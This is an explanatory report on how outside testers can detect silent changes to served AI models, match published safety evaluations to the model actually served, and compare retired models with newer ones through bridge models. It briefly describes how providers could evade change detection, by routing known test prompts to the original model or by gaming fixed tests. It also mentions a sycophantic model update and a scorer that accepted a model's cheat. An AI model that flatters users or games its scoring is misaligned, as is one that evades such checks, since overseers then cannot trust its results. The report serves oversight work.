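Quantization, which reduces a model's numerical precision, is hard to detect from the model's text. Software trained to recognise a model's style could not tell quantized models from the originals, with accuracy near 50%. Standard tests also showed little difference. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 77.8% after quantization. For smaller models, model equality testing detected quantization less than 20% of the time, even when the quantized version supplied every answer. Gao and colleagues had found that it detected the same kind of quantization well, so its power seems to depend heavily on the model and setup.

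Changes that affect only some requests are even harder to detect. When a quantized model supplied 20% of the answers, model equality testing flagged a difference no more often than it would have if nothing had changed. The routing fault in Claude Sonnet 4 affected at most 16% of requests, so this test could easily have missed it.

Tests can also raise false alarms. Cai and colleagues found that different companies' software can produce noticeably different text from the same model. A tester can set her threshold high enough to tolerate ordinary differences in temperature, system prompts and similar settings. But *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that with such a threshold and 200 requests, model equality testing had no power to detect a host that secretly used another model for 10% of requests. Nor did the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based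 Uniformity Test* (2025), which compares a host's answers with those of a copy that the tester runs herself.

API-TAIL's own method adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, then counts the answers that still look very unlikely for the claimed model. It detected the main substitutes 33% to 100% of the time. It requires a copy of the weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

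A provider can also make detection harder, deliberately or not. It could send well-known test prompts to the original model, stop returning log probabilities, or refuse very short requests. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 when customers reached it through OpenRouter, which ruled out the one-token check on that route. Cai and colleagues consider the most robust solution to be hardware that certifies which software and weights are running. In their trial, it reduced the throughput of a busy server by less than 3%, but only the provider can install it.

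### What an alarm says about dangerous capabilities

An alarm shows that the outputs have changed but not why, and even a trivial change can set it off. On one endpoint in the hourly study, the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests that the host had changed only how it converted tokens into text.

The size of the difference isn't a reliable guide to its importance either. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between systems with the difference in their scores on a programming test and found that distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in score differences (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of systems were far apart even though both solved fewer than 10% of the problems, because they gave different kinds of wrong answer.

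The absence of an alarm can mislead a tester of dangerous capabilities even more. A new filter that blocks only requests about hacking would not affect how a model continues the letter "x" or picks a colour, so the model's hacking score could fall sharply while every fingerprint stayed the same. Testers can reduce this risk by using model equality testing with prompts that resemble their real tasks.

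A cheap check is most useful for deciding when to run an expensive capability test. If the check detects a possible change in June, the tester can repeat the capability test then instead of waiting until December, and she has a much better idea of when the change happened.

All of these methods require a baseline from before the change. A tester can collect one for less than a dollar when she runs her capability test in January, but if she waits until December, the system may already have changed. Old transcripts may help if they contain many answers to the same prompts under recorded settings. A published score alone is not enough for any of these methods.

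## Whether a published safety evaluation can be matched to the model being served

To detect a change, a tester compares a model's new answers with answers she saved earlier. She usually can't do this with a developer's own safety tests, because the developer ran them before release and published scores, not full answers. To know whether those scores describe the system she can use today, she needs three things:

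- The developer names the exact snapshot it tested.
- She can still send requests to that snapshot.
- Something other than the provider's word shows that the system answering her is the one the developer tested.

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 5 of 100 hacking tasks, and an outside tester runs the same tasks and gets 30. If she doesn't know which snapshot of the model the developer tested, she may have run a different one. If the developer's snapshot has been retired, she can't rerun the tasks on it to check. Even if she uses the snapshot named in the report, the provider may have loosened a filter since the report was published.

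Abraham and Bucknall call the link between a published evaluation and the model being served a chain of custody, after the records that show who has held a piece of evidence. They also ask whether the developer describes its method in enough detail for others to repeat the test. A developer that gave the model one attempt at each task will report a lower score than a tester who allows ten.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

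Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers and seven inference hosts on how much they disclose about their models after release. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about each developer, covering version names, changelogs, chat applications, retirement, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. Another four questions apply only to hosts.

One rater assigned all the scores, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. They searched for counterexamples before accepting any result where every developer scored zero on a question.

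| Developer | Points | Maximum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 37 | 62.2% |
| Cohere | 22 | 35 | 62.9% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 37 | 54.1% |
| Google | 18 | 37 | 48.6% |
| xAI | 15 | 37 | 40.5% |
| Mistral | 15 | 37 | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 37 | 40.5% |
| AI21 | 12 | 35 | 34.3% |
| Meta | 8 | 37 | 21.6% |

Cohere and AI21 have a lower maximum because the two questions about chat applications don't apply to them.

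These totals are a poor guide to whether an outsider can match an evaluation to a served model. Under the scoring rules, a developer can earn up to 12 points for how it handles retirement but only one for making the full match possible. The answers to individual questions are more useful:

| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
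| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| A documented name that testers can pin | 5 |
| A public list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 (Anthropic, partly) |
| A way to match an API response to a safety evaluation | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

Most of these developers publish serious safety results, but they don't give outsiders the means to connect the results to a running system.

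Eight developers keep a changelog, but only two use it to flag changes that affect safety. The paper gives the number of developers that document changes in the behaviour of individual versions as four in the text but three in the coded results. It also gives claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, although Anthropic documents that name as a fixed snapshot. Neither error affects the main finding, but the second shows that even specialists can misread a model name.

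Six of the seven hosts met three of the four hosting criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it serves each model.

The scorecard measures what developers disclose, so a low score doesn't mean that a developer changes its models secretly or tests them badly. Meta's score is less certain than the others because its API was in preview or behind a waiting list for parts of the study. Nobody independently scored the providers a second time, so it isn't clear how far another rater would agree.

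*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, another review, reached the same main conclusion. None of the seven developers and six hosts it covers publishes everything needed to fully match an evaluation to the model being served. In its four small experiments, behaviour varied with the host, the language, the type of response and the date. The researchers couldn't attribute these differences to a particular cause because there was no public link between the served system and a tested version.

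Developers may also be becoming less open in general. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. But the 2025 edition added questions and companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, so the two averages aren't fully comparable.

### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 to show how the link between a published evaluation and the model being served can be lost. OpenAI published a 40-page system card, its safety report for the model, with scores for several variants and categories of harmful content. The card lists the tested systems as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers can request dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced which scores.

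A tester might reasonably guess that OpenAI tested the August snapshot, which carries the model's release date. But if her scores differed from OpenAI's, she couldn't rule out a wrong guess as the cause. She also couldn't tell which revision of OpenAI's usage policies applied during the tests, because those policies cover the whole service rather than individual versions.

Outsiders have until 11 December 2026, when GPT-5 leaves the API, to check whether its published safety evaluation matches the model being served. If OpenAI waited until after that date to name the tested snapshot, outsiders could no longer rerun the evaluation on it.

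Anthropic came closest to naming the tested model. It states in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores among several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards.

Reporting the highest score across snapshots is sensible for judging how dangerous a model could be, since a safeguard might fail, but it makes the result harder to check. Suppose three internal snapshots solve 31, 40 and 35 tasks, and the developer releases the last one but reports 40. An outside tester who gets 35 might wrongly suspect that the developer has changed the model or added a filter. Publishing the released snapshot's score alongside the maximum would avoid this confusion.

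Even if a report named the snapshot for every score, testers would still rely on the provider to tell them which model they were testing. The API returns a model name with each answer, but the provider supplies that name. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the name were the ones the developer had evaluated.

### What a hash can prove

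The host Replicate has a stronger way of naming versions. It identifies each one by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available through its API. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string:

h = H(file)

A hash function computes a short string, called a hash, from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, it is practically impossible to find two different files with the same hash. A tester who records a model's hash with her score in January can request exactly that version in December.

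Of the providers Abraham and Bucknall studied, they found that only Replicate binds a model's name to one fixed version. They take this as evidence that such binding is technically possible and that other providers choose not to do it. Their conclusion seems right about names, but it is harder to prove what a closed model's server is running.

A tester can download an open model's weights and calculate their hash herself, but for a closed model she would see only a string supplied by the developer. She couldn't confirm that it came from the weights the developer tested or that the server used those weights to answer her. A hash of the weights also wouldn't cover the system prompt, filters or routing.

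A developer could hash those parts too. But a hash shows only whether something has changed, not how much. Correcting a typo in the system prompt would change the hash, and so would removing the filter that blocks hacking requests.

A published hash would still have some value for a closed model, because it would commit the developer to a particular file. A regulator or auditor who later gained access to the weights could calculate their hash and compare it with the one in the safety report, so a developer that had substituted different weights would risk exposure. Checking which weights are answering a particular request would require more, such as the certifying hardware that Cai and colleagues recommend.

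### Whether testers are allowed to benchmark

A tester who has the right snapshot may still worry about the provider's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall judge that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, the use of standard tests to measure and compare models. Their count includes two kinds of clause with quite different effects.

Of the developers, only Cohere explicitly restricts benchmarking. Its terms prohibit using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Together AI, one of the hosts, also bans benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to develop competing products. Abraham and Bucknall argue that a provider could plausibly apply these clauses to benchmarking, so they score both kinds as restrictions.

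The six developers are therefore best described as having terms that could discourage testers, not terms that forbid testing. A university group that publishes safety scores isn't obviously building a competing product, and METR and Epoch AI regularly publish results for models from several of these companies. The paper also blurs the distinction in its GPT-5 example by describing OpenAI's terms as restricting "competing-system benchmarking".

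In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a competing-product clause, and according to press reports that Abraham and Bucknall cite, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. The case shows that a provider can enforce such a clause by cutting off access, though Anthropic might not treat an academic group the same way as a direct competitor. Losing access would do more harm to a group halfway through a year-long series of tests than to one running a single test.

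Cohere discloses a larger share of the scorecard's items than any other developer but has the most restrictive terms on checking its models, so disclosure and permission need separate scores.

### What EU rules require

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them for regulators and for companies that build products on them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it agree to keep their documentation up to date and retain earlier versions for ten years after a model's release.

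The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* provides some of the information needed to match an evaluation to the model being served. The provider lists the public versions that the document covers and supplies evidence of the model's authenticity "where available". This evidence could be a secure hash for a downloadable model or the endpoint's URL for a hosted one. The URL is very weak evidence because the provider can change the system behind it at any time.

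Most of this information doesn't reach independent testers. Under the Code, providers give regulators documentation through the European Commission's AI Office, and only when the Office requests it. The form also seems to make the evidence of authenticity available only to regulators, not to companies that build on the model.

Providers of the most capable models have further duties to assess risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's signatories go through its risk process before they release a new model or significantly update an existing one. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a full assessment before release, lighter evaluations at set points in the model's life, and another full assessment before the company updates its safety report.

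It is often unclear which changes are significant enough to count. Abraham and Bucknall object that the rules use terms such as "material change" without tying them to measurable behaviour. The Commission suggests a threshold, based on computing power, for deciding when a model has been substantially modified, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning. A new system prompt requires no training, so the threshold would miss it even if the prompt changed the model's answers considerably.

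The European Commission's chapter on safety and security also covers models rather than complete AI systems, although it expects signatories to consider the surrounding system and the computing power available when people use the model. A provider therefore has to consider filters and tools when it assesses risk, but this does not by itself require it to tell outsiders each time it changes them.

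Some older models may be retired before they have to comply with the rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Anthropic has already retired Claude Opus 4 from its own service, and OpenAI plans to withdraw o3 this month. Both models were released before August 2025, so the deadline will come after their developers have stopped offering them.

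Meta and DeepSeek had not signed the Code as of January 2026, according to an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. They still have to comply with the Act itself.

None of these provisions requires a provider to keep an old version available for testing. A developer can meet its obligations by documenting a model and keeping the documents for ten years, even if it retires the model. A regulator could use those documents to establish what the developer had tested, but nobody could use them to rerun the test.

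### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the vague terms with three triggers, each with its own consequence:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on standard tests, a marked change in refusals on fixed safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | A full new safety evaluation and possibly a review of the model's legal classification |
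| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a set threshold | Updated documentation |
| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, filters, search sources, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) | Disclosure within a fixed period |

The component trigger would do most to help testers interpret changes in the serving stack. When Grok 4's ratings on the web shifted in November 2025, Scarso and colleagues couldn't tell whether xAI had changed the system prompt or the routing. The trigger would have required xAI to disclose either change.

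The rule works less well for accidental changes. In August 2025, Anthropic accidentally misrouted some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, and it had no change to log until it found the fault. The drift trigger could catch such faults, but only if the monitoring is sensitive enough to detect a problem that affects a minority of requests.

The drift trigger also depends on which prompts are used. If a regulator's prompts had shared the gap in OpenAI's own tests in April 2025, the sycophantic update to GPT-4o might not have crossed the threshold.

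Abraham and Bucknall don't settle where the thresholds should be, and a badly chosen one could cause many false alarms. In the earlier example, the model has an even chance of solving each of 33 tasks and always gives the same result on the other 67. If a rise of at least five points triggers a full re-evaluation, and the provider runs the test once before an update and once after it, chance alone will trigger a re-evaluation about 13% of the time. Averaging ten runs before the update and ten after would almost eliminate these false alarms, but would require ten times as many runs.

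A threshold can also miss gradual change. If a provider makes five updates that each raise the score by four points, none crosses a five-point threshold when compared with the version just before it, even though the total gain is 20 points. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each update with the last fully evaluated version, but the provider would then need to keep that version running, or at least keep its results on the same test.

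Providers might also learn to do well on the fixed tests while their models change in other ways. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to secret ones. New tests are harder to game, but their results can't be compared with earlier ones unless someone can run the old model on the new tasks. METR had this problem in January. Keeping a secret core of tasks unchanged and rotating the rest would be a reasonable compromise, at least until models solved the whole core.

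Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist the system because it would add work, expose them to more audits and reduce their freedom to make changes. They point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. AI providers change their products much more often, though, so similar rules could produce more notices than people would read.

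To limit the burden of assessment, *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article by the policy organisation The Future Society, recommends a full risk assessment only for updates that add capabilities or features, or bring a model to new platforms. Minor improvements would get a simpler assessment or none. The organisation analysed 143 changelogs from five developers and judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while 4.8% mainly improved safety or security.

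The 61.1% figure is a broad measure of potential risk because the category includes wider distribution as well as new abilities. The analysis also can't cover changes that developers left out of their changelogs.

Sorting updates by type takes less work because the provider can do it before running any tests, but the provider has to predict what the update will do. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to GPT-4o to have subtle effects, so it might well have classed the update as a minor improvement. Measured triggers are better at detecting unexpected effects, provided the tests include the behaviour that changes.

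Neither proposal is enough by itself to match a published evaluation to the model being served. Even if a provider disclosed every change and repeated every evaluation, outsiders would still have no proof that the served system was the one tested.

### Safe harbours and audits

Abraham and Bucknall also propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. Testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Notifying the provider after the test would be safer, because a provider that knew about it in advance could treat the tester's account differently.

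Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, support a similar protection, with conditions such as responsible disclosure. They want it to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, which is important for a tester whose whole series depends on one account. Developers could offer much of this protection in their own terms without waiting for legislation. (Ben Bucknall co-wrote both papers, so they aren't entirely independent endorsements of the idea.)

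The two papers differ more on how to establish that an evaluation applies to the served model. The scorecard measures what anyone can verify from public information. Brundage and colleagues would give independent auditors access to confidential information and have them publish their conclusions. They define four levels of assurance:

| Level | What auditors could check about the served model | Rough cost |
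|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several versions and settings through an API, relying heavily on the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Whether the audited model matches the deployed one, using statistical signatures | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Changes over several years, using continuous monitoring and full access | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | The running system itself, using certifying hardware and tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year |

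Level 2 would supply much of the missing evidence. An auditor with access to the tested version could record its characteristic outputs and compare them with those of the public service. Like other statistical checks, this comparison could miss problems such as small changes and faults that affect few requests, but it would give outsiders more evidence than the developer's word. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year, but described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible at the time.

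An auditor's conclusion can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", meaning changes to the serving stack after an audit. They recommend that certificates state the model version, safety settings and access route they cover, and that auditors flag or downgrade a certificate when any of these changes materially. This would be more useful to a tester than an undated safety report because she could see when the certificate stopped applying. But there is still no agreement on what counts as a material change.

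Audits would leave most outsiders relying on the auditor's access. If a company published only a summary, a university group couldn't rerun the confidential tests behind it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could check an auditor's work by having a second auditor repeat it with equivalent access. That would work only while the developer could still run the version the first auditor examined.

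## Comparing models that can no longer be tested side by side

If a model is due to be retired, testers can run it on their new tests while it is still available. Once it is retired, they have to compare it with newer models indirectly. They can link its scores to newer ones through other models that were run on both the old and new tests, analyse its saved runs again, or use an open-weight model to check that the test hasn't changed.

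### Linking tests through shared models

Item response theory is a statistical method from education for comparing students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a similar method to AI tests. They give each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

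A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The test's slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two tests with the same difficulty. A model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on the test with a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 more on the test with a slope of 0.21.

Nobody can measure these quantities directly, so a program searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Missing scores are tolerable if enough models have taken several of the same tests, and the team left out any model with three scores or fewer. On the resulting scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

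### An example with one bridge model

Suppose a developer has retired model A, which solved 50% of the tasks on test X. The tester now uses a harder test, Y, on which a new model, C, solves 73%. She can't compare A and C on X if that test's tasks have leaked into training data or its software no longer runs. But she had tested a bridge model, B, on both tests, and it solved 73% of the tasks on X and 50% on Y.

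If both tests have a slope of 1, the gap between a model's ability and a test's difficulty is ln(score / (1 − score)). This is 0 for a score of 50% and about 1 for 73%. She can then work from A to C:

1. A scored 50% on X, so A's ability equals X's difficulty. Call both 0.
2. B scored 73% on X, so B's ability is 1.
3. B scored 50% on Y, so Y's difficulty is also 1.
4. C scored 73% on Y, so C's ability is 2.

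C is therefore about 2 units above A. Each of the four scores adds some chance error. The standard error of each gap is about 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of independent tasks and p is the success rate. With 50 tasks, that is 0.28 for a score of 50% and 0.32 for 73%. The combined standard error is √(0.28² + 0.32² + 0.28² + 0.32²), or about 0.6, so the true difference could plausibly be between 0.8 and 3.2 units.

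If A were still available, the tester could run it on Y and compare it with C directly, with a standard error of about 0.45. Comparing A and C through B therefore increases the standard error by about a third. A biased bridge model can do more harm, because adding tasks to the tests does not remove the bias.

| What happened | Estimated lead of C over A |
|---|---|
| The original example | 2.0 units |
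| B's developer trained it on tasks like those in X, so it scored 82% there | 2.5 units |
| A filter made B refuse a fifth of the tasks in Y, so it scored 40% there | 2.4 units |
| A filter made both B and C refuse a fifth of Y, so they scored 40% and 58% | 1.7 units |
| No model took both tests | No estimate |

In the last row, the tester knows only that A's ability equals X's difficulty and that C's ability is 1 unit above Y's difficulty. She can't compare A with C unless she has another way to compare the difficulty of X and Y. METR has one because it measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human, although it calls this a very imperfect proxy for how hard the task is for a model.

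With a single bridge model, testers also can't tell whether the slopes are wrong. If Y's slope were 2, C's score of 73% would put it only half a unit above B and 1.5 units above A. Several bridge models of different abilities would help estimate the slope. Using four with results like B's would also cut the standard error from 0.60 to 0.48, and testers might spot a biased one if its results disagreed with the others.

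### How reliable is the Epoch Capabilities Index?

Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the original paper, and some Google DeepMind staff co-wrote it. But Epoch AI owns the index and publishes the code.

Ho and colleagues cross-validated their formula by testing its predictions on scores left out of the fit. They report a mean squared error of 0.0098, or a typical error of about ten percentage points. In the example above, ten points near the middle of the scale would be about 0.4 units, more than the chance error in a single score from 50 tasks.

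The overall trend was more stable. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year. When they repeated the analysis 100 times with randomly chosen subsets of the tests, the median was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the test that anchors the scale made little difference. Including models with fewer scores left most ability estimates similar but produced more outliers, so the estimates are least certain for retired models with only a few old scores.

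Models also have different strengths, which a single ability number can't represent. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test with images. If a Claude model were the only model tested on both, GeoBench would look harder than it is, and the next model to take it would look more capable than it is.

None of these checks can show how GPT-4 would have scored on a test written after its retirement. Cross-validation hides existing scores, mostly from tests that suited the models of their time reasonably well. Predictions far beyond that range are probably less accurate.

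Epoch AI now reports a 90% interval for each model's ECI value and requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 can remain a reference point after OpenAI retires it, because its old scores are on file, but outsiders won't be able to add new ones. Epoch AI also warns that a model's value may shift slightly when other models or tests enter the data, even if its own scores stay the same. Anyone who quotes an ECI value for a retired model should therefore record the edition's date and compare the value only with others from that edition.

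The method already influences assessments of how fast AI is improving. According to an unofficial summary, hugobowne's *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal tests. Few models link those tests to the public ones, so its values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's index in November to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

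Outsiders can't repeat that calculation. It includes unreleased models, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Changes of pace are hard to detect in any case. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. METR's analysis is different, so 38% isn't its error rate, but the result is a reason to want other evidence.

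Some people also convert ECI values into time horizons. Ho and colleagues found a close relationship between the two (R² = 0.85), which people can use to estimate a horizon for a model that METR never tested. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such extrapolations greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can complete. Even if the conversion reproduces METR's figures well, it doesn't account for whatever METR's tasks leave out.

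### Bridge runs before a retirement date

In a bridge run, testers run an existing model on a new test so that later results can be linked to earlier ones. In Epoch AI's collection of cybersecurity scores, o3 and earlier models have results from the original setup of OpenAI's hacking puzzles, while GPT-5 and later models have results from a revised setup. Epoch AI lists no model with results from both, so it has to connect the two through other tests. One published run of o3 in the revised setup would have provided a direct link.

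Before a model is retired, the tester's most urgent task is to run it on the new test, because the tester already has its score on the old one. METR did this with two OpenAI models before January's update. If the new test isn't finished, the tester can run the tasks that are ready and save the results.

A tester learns most from tasks that the old model sometimes solves. With 50 tasks, the standard error of the model's log-odds of success is 0.28 at a score of 50% and 0.65 at a score of 95%. A score of 0% shows only that the test is much too hard for that model. A newer model is then a better link between the old and new tests, provided it also has a score on the old one.

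A sensible order would be:

1. Run the new test with the scaffold and settings planned for later models.
2. Run the old test with the same scaffold and settings.
3. Run part of the new test with the old scaffold and settings.
4. Use any remaining time for extra runs and for the short prompts that detect silent updates.

The second step shows how much the new setup changes the score on familiar tasks. The third checks whether the setup has the same effect on new tasks, as METR did for three models when it changed its software. METR needs one to two weeks for a full evaluation, so Anthropic's 60 days' notice should be enough for all four steps if the tester is ready when the notice arrives.

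Testers have to plan settings that later models will accept, which rules out temperature 0 for linking older results to the newest Claude models. Token limits should match too, since a higher limit may let a model solve more tasks.

It also helps to run the old model and its successor over the same days, alternating between them task by task, so that a fault in the testers' equipment affects both about equally. If testers ran one model in October and the other in December, they could mistake such a fault for a difference between the models.

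Using models from at least two developers reduces the risk that one company's strengths distort the link. A tester who finishes a new test in January 2027 won't be able to run o3 or GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, but should still be able to use Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic doesn't expect to retire before 5 February.

Every time she replaces the test, she needs another bridge, and the errors accumulate. If she uses one model like B at each change, the standard error of the comparison between the oldest and newest models grows from 0.60 after one change to 0.95 after four. Any biases add further error, and they can all be in the same direction if she always uses models from the same company.

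### What saved runs can replace

METR's correction of March 2026 shows how much a tester can do with old results. Until 3 March, the program that fits METR's success curves had mistakenly included a penalty for steep ones. It looked for the time horizon h and slope b that maximised

C × L(h, b) − b²

where L measures how well the curve fits the results (the log-likelihood) and C was 10. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, this moved the point at which success falls to 50% towards longer tasks, so correcting it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR now sets C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

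METR almost certainly made this correction from saved results alone. The mistake was in the calculation done after the runs, so fixing it didn't require new ones. METR's explanation mentions no new runs, though it doesn't explicitly say there were none. METR recalculated the horizons of all the models it had tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had retired on 19 February.

METR then used the same kind of data to see how much other choices matter. The table gives the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 under several of them:

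| Analysis | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |

Surprisingly, better results on short tasks lower the horizon in the second row. This is because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR considers the adjustment for human times very uncertain. It chose Opus 4.6 because that model was near the limit of METR's tasks and therefore the most sensitive to such choices.

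Outsiders can do similar work because METR publishes its raw data and analysis code. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* applies item response theory to the results and, in an appendix, combines METR's old and new data to cover every model, including those METR never ran on the new tasks. In the main analysis, four growth curves fitted the past data equally well but gave different forecasts.

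This kind of analysis requires the result of each task. Ho and colleagues had to use overall percentages because more detailed results aren't published for many tests. As a result, arbitrarily splitting one test into two would roughly double its weight in their index. A tester who has only a percentage also can't remove a faulty task from an old score.

A tester can do more with full transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and every reply from its tools. If she discovers that her scoring program accepted a cheat, she can search the old transcripts for it and correct the scores. She can also count refusals separately from failed attempts. For tasks that produce a program or change a computer's files, she needs to save those files too, because a new scorer may have to run them.

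But a transcript can't show what the model would have done in a different situation. Suppose a model chose the wrong tool at step 3 and spent 40 more steps on a hopeless approach. A better prompt might have prevented the mistake, but the model would then have seen different results and made different choices from step 4 onwards. Nobody can reconstruct those choices from the old run, or use it to determine how the model would have handled a new task.

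If a tester recorded when each success occurred, she can calculate how many tasks a model solved in the first 10 million tokens of a 100-million-token run. But if the run stopped at 10 million tokens and the model has since been retired, she can't extend it to find out how many more tasks the model would have solved.

### Open-weight models as fixed reference points

A tester who keeps a copy of an open model's weights can run that model alongside the closed models every time she uses her test. The open model can then serve as a lasting point of comparison between closed models tested at different times, because no developer can retire her copy. Since its weights stay the same, a shift in its scores can also reveal changes in the test.

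Suppose a closed model's average score falls from 71% in January to 66% in December, while the open reference model's falls from 40% to 34%. On the log-odds scale, the two drops are nearly equal, at 0.23 and 0.26. If the tester ran both models often enough to rule out chance, a change in her scaffold or scoring program is a more likely cause than a change in the closed service. If the reference model had stayed at 40%, she would have more reason to suspect the closed service.

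A reference model only works if it stays the same, and keeping the same weights doesn't guarantee that. Chauvin and colleagues monitored hosted endpoints serving open models and found about one suspected change per endpoint per year. Hosts may also use different numerical precision, and small differences grow over a long task.

The safest approach is for the tester to run the model on hardware she controls and save the whole setup: the weights and their hash, the serving software, the numerical precision, the template that formats each prompt, and the sampling settings. She should also record the chip type and the number of requests processed together, because both can affect rounding. If she has to change any of these, she can first run the old and new setups side by side, as she would with a retiring model.

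When a group can't afford the hardware to run a model itself, a host that reserves capacity and discloses the numerical precision it uses is the next best option. The group should still save reference answers, because the host could change something by mistake.

Open models have two weaknesses when used to link an old test to a new one. They eventually become too weak for new tests, so the tester has to add a stronger reference model while the old one still solves some tasks. Epoch AI also reports some evidence that developers of open models optimise more aggressively for popular tests. An open model may therefore score too high on an old public test but not on a new private one. This would make the new test look harder than it is and exaggerate the progress of closed models tested on it. Linking two private tests avoids most of this problem.

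### Using these methods for dangerous capabilities

Tests of dangerous capabilities often contain few tasks. With ten independent tasks in each test instead of 50, the standard error in the example rises from 0.6 to about 1.35. C's estimated lead of 2 units would then be compatible with no lead. The steps of a simulated attack can provide less information than the same number of independent tasks, because a model that gets stuck at step 5 never gets to try step 6.

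Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cybersecurity index, built in the same way as the ECI but with 34 cybersecurity benchmarks added because the general index has almost none. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the April version of Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in this index, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. The evidence for a jump is fairly strong, but the size of the jump is uncertain.

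Epoch AI scales each specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the hacking index can reveal a sudden jump in hacking ability but not whether that ability has grown faster than general ability over several years.

Many of the tests are private. This keeps their tasks out of training data, but it also means that only the owner can do a bridge run. Epoch AI had to read some scores from published graphs, and it couldn't confirm the details of one company's test. It also couldn't use AISI's "Cooling Tower" result for Mythos Preview, because Epoch needed the average number of steps, which the result didn't include. Owners of private tests could make linking much easier by publishing a result for each task, identified only by a code number.

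They also need to publish how many attempts each model had. OpenAI counts one of its simulated attacks as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, so a model with a 10% chance per attempt would pass about 81% of the time. Scores remain comparable if every model on that test gets 16 attempts, because the formula treats it as an easier test. Combining these scores with single-attempt scores on the same test would make the models with more attempts look more capable.

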